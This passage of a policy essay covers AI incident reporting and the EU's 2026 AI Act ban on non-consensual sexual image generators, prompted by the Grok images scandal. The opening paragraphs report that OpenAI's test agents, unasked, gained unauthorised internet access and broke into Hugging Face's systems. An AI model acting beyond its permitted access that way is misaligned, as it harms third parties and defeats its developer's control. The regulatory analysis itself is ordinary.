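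An annual audit of the kind Illinois will require from 2028 could have examined why OpenAI kept testing after the alert of 27 June, which was a failure of the company's procedures rather than a property of either model. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the incident, but only on terms that OpenAI accepted. Mission Local reports that they could examine only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to look into how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. An auditor with legal powers would not need to accept such limits. But a yearly audit would be more useful for finding poor procedures than for stopping an attack in progress.

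State senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion. This is plausible, because the bill's reportable incidents included a critical failure of a developer's controls and a model acting on its own without a user's request, even if no one was injured. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument as it can under SB 53.

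Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures, even if the events cause no harm. Companies would also report regularly on their most capable unreleased models, and agencies would have the power to investigate and update the rules. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

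The main argument against wider reporting duties is that they could discourage testing. Developers turn off safeguards in a sandbox to learn what a model can do before they release it, and a company that must report every unexpected result may test less. California's emergency office also told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. To partly address the concern about testing, Arnold and Llerena propose minimum standards for risk assessments, so that a company cannot avoid reports by testing less, and suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports.

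A narrower rule could exempt failures that stay inside the sandbox and require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to the internet or to another company's systems. It would not depend on deception, future risk or whether the developer planned to sell the model. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to report in late May, more than six weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

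## Sexual-image generators: a harmful use that no list contained

A list of uses would not have covered OpenAI's test agents, because nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. Legislators could easily have listed making sexual images of real people without their consent, but the AI Act of 2024 did not ban this use or classify it as high-risk. The EU added a ban in 2026, after people had used Grok, the chatbot that xAI built into the social network X, to make such images on a huge scale.

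### The images made with Grok

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of women and children by removing their clothes, putting them in bikinis or posing them sexually. Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could count them. The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. It conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

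The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, counted men and children as well and got a higher figure. It used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, were sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total. CCDH also estimated that 23,000 images showed children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. This estimate is less certain because it rests on only about 100 images in the sample.

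Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that CCDH did not check whether the people shown had consented, so the 3 million images may include some that were not abusive. Even if only a tenth showed real people who had not consented, that would be 300,000 images in 11 days.

Many smaller tools do the same thing. Between December 2025 and March 2026, YouTube and X directed over 5.7 million users to "nudify" apps, which undress people in photographs, according to research summarised in OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* (2026). The Law Gazette (2026) cites a count of 55 such apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse images, finds that AI still accounts for a small share of them, but IWF (2026) reports that volume and severity have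 risen steeply since 2023.

Ding et al. (2026) describe psychological, physical, financial and reputational harm to victims, some of whom withdraw from the internet. Politicians are frequent targets. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50, including about one in six of the women, though some of these names led only to old search results or to requests for images. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online, and 22 members appeared on pages that linked their names to a nudify app.

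### The first response

Grok's image generation became available only to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (2026), while Elon Musk, who owns X, called the criticism an "excuse for censorship". X restricted the feature further on 14 January, but Engadget reported that the separate Grok app still produced images that undressed people.

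The European Commission opened an investigation of X that month under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* explains that the DSA covers Grok as part of X but may not cover a standalone nudify app. Regulators in Brazil, Canada, Hong Kong and the United States expressed concern or opened inquiries, according to IAPP's *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps*. Britain had passed a law in 2025 against creating or requesting such images of adults, but the offence took effect only on 6 February 2026.

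### Why the 2024 Act did not ban these tools

Article 5 originally banned eight practices, none of which explicitly covered sexual images. Editing a photograph also falls outside the eight areas of the high-risk list, so the Commission could not have added it to that list with a delegated act. The high-risk tier would also have been a poor fit, because its requirements are meant to make risky but useful products safer, and better documentation would not make a nudify app acceptable.

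The Act did require labels on deepfakes, but that duty began in August 2026, seven months after the Grok controversy. An earlier start would have helped little. A label stops viewers from mistaking a fake for a real photograph, but the image can humiliate the woman in it even when viewers know it is fake.

The strictest model rules start at a compute level far above that of image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3, and Ding et al. trace this technology back to smaller face-swapping models. xAI trains much larger models, and developers are supposed to consider fundamental rights under the Code of Practice, so the model rules might have required xAI to address the problem. But those rules would have applied only if Grok's image generator was part of a model with systemic risk, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

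Legislators could have foreseen this use. According to the Law Gazette, advertising for nudify services on major platforms had grown by more than 2,400% by 2023, the year negotiators settled the Act's main terms.

### How the ban entered the Act

In November 2025 the Commission had proposed a package to simplify the AI Act. The package became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which also postponed the high-risk duties. The proposal contained no ban on sexual images, as the law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. On 15 January, 57 members of the European Parliament, from the centre-right to the far left, asked for a ban, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026).

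Spain then proposed a ban in the Council. In comments published by the Council of the EU (2026), Belgium supported the aim but did not want it to delay the rest of the package, and Germany reserved its position. The Council and the European Parliament each adopted a version in March and agreed on a common text in May. The Parliament approved the whole package in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, about 11 months after the Grok images began to spread.

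### What the new prohibitions require

The Regulation adds two points to Article 5, which the Commission's page counts together as a ninth ban. According to the official text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), one point covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, without "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The other covers child sexual abuse material, with an exception for lawful work such as police investigations and safety testing.

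A provider may not sell a system whose intended purpose is to make this material. It also may not sell a general system that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards if such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can obtain without significant technical modification.

Suppose Birch sells a photo editor to online shops, and a customer uses it to make a colleague appear naked in a photograph. Birch never intended this, but it has broken the law if the editor reliably produces such images on request and Birch took no adequate precautions. The European Union suggests several precautions in the Regulation's preamble, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. Birch's safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently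 unlikely. Birch must also correct weaknesses that users report.

Foreseeable misuse cannot by itself put a system on the high-risk list, but it can now make an image generator illegal. A ban based only on intended purpose would have missed many tools. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, examined apps that are not marketed for nudity and found most of them unsafe.

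The non-profit AI Forensics tested the nine most popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face by giving each one plain request to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture. Seven complied, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026). Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, so effective safeguards seem feasible, at least for companies that run their own models. In *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics found signs of output checks in only 3% of the tools it audited.

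| Example | Position of the provider |
|---|---|
| App sold for undressing people in photographs | Banned |
| General image editor that undresses people on a plain request | Banned |
| The same editor with state-of-the-art filters that a few users get around | Allowed, if the provider takes reasonable steps to fix reported weaknesses |
| Generator of sexual images of consenting adults | Allowed, with a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent |
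| Editor that adds clothing or a bikini and reveals no intimate parts | Outside the ban |
| Medical simulation with the patient's consent | Outside the ban |

*Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026) welcomed the ban but warned that it must not affect legitimate uses, and the exclusions address much of that concern. They also leave out some of what happened on X, where users often asked Grok to put women in bikinis. Such an image is banned only if it exposes intimate parts, which include the buttocks, or shows sexually explicit activity. Nobody has published how many of the 3 million images would meet the new definition.

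The ban applies to deployers only if they use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. A shop that uses a badly protected editor for product photographs does not breach the ban, even if the editor produces a nude image by accident. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that the ban covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose. That is probably too broad, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. A pupil who uses an app at home to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph would then be a matter for criminal law.

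### Downloadable models and anonymous sellers

Both prohibitions apply to AI systems, and a file of model weights is not a system on its own. A web page where visitors can run an image model probably is one, so whoever publishes it may have to add safeguards. The position of someone who uploads only the weights is less clear. The preamble mentions open-source releases only to say that corrective measures should take account of how the provider released the system. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports finding dozens of models on Hugging Face designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities, contrary to the site's rules.

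Shultz and colleagues wanted the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models, as well as "gateway" sites that link a politician's portrait to a nudify app. The Commission's guidelines could address both, and the draft is open for comment until 8 January 2027.

National authorities and the AI Office can fine violators up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. Many nudify sites have anonymous operators outside the EU, who may ignore a fine. The Commission therefore also used the Digital Services Act on the first day of the ban to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep people from finding the apps. This may be more effective than fines, since app stores are often the main way users get the apps.

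### How much other law already covered

Opponents of AI-specific rules can point out that much of this conduct was already illegal. Several countries have criminal laws against sexual deepfakes, and according to Shultz and colleagues, a sexualised deepfake of an identifiable politician clearly violates the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. Grok's restrictions also came months before the new ban, though the effect of existing law is hard to separate from that of public anger.

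This argument works well for people who make or share the images, and for X, a large company that regulators can easily find. It is weaker for those who sell the tools. Transformer noted in December 2025 that neither the United States nor Britain had explicitly banned distributing such tools. Shultz and colleagues add that the GDPR largely depends on victims finding the images and complaining, and that the DSA's strongest duties apply only to very large platforms and search engines, not to small sites like the 200 they searched.

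The new ban applies to a seller before there is a victim, which the older laws mostly did not. It will probably help most with ordinary image tools made by identifiable companies, because an anonymous seller who already ignores the GDPR has little reason to obey the AI Act.

### Amending a list after the harm

The Regulation is dated 8 July, less than six months after the lawmakers' request of 15 January, whereas the original Act took about three years. This shows that the EU can extend a list of uses quickly, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. A law to amend the Act was already under negotiation, the images were public, researchers could count them within weeks, and few politicians wanted to defend them.

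Even so, the ban came too late for the people in the Grok images. Copies and traces of such images can last for years. Shultz and colleagues still found search results for one deepfake site nearly four months after authorities seized it.

Other harms are much harder to see. The patients whom the biased hospital program passed over had no image to show a journalist, and even OpenAI did not notice the attack by its own agents for a week. If someone used a biological model to help start an epidemic, the first visible sign might be the epidemic, and regulators might not add that use to a list until people had already died.

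For harms like these, a law has to require precautions before the first disaster. The 2026 ban does this for image generators by requiring providers to have safeguards even if nobody has yet misused their products. But legislators could write that duty because they knew which images they wanted to prevent and could describe them in a sentence, which nobody can do for every dangerous DNA sequence.
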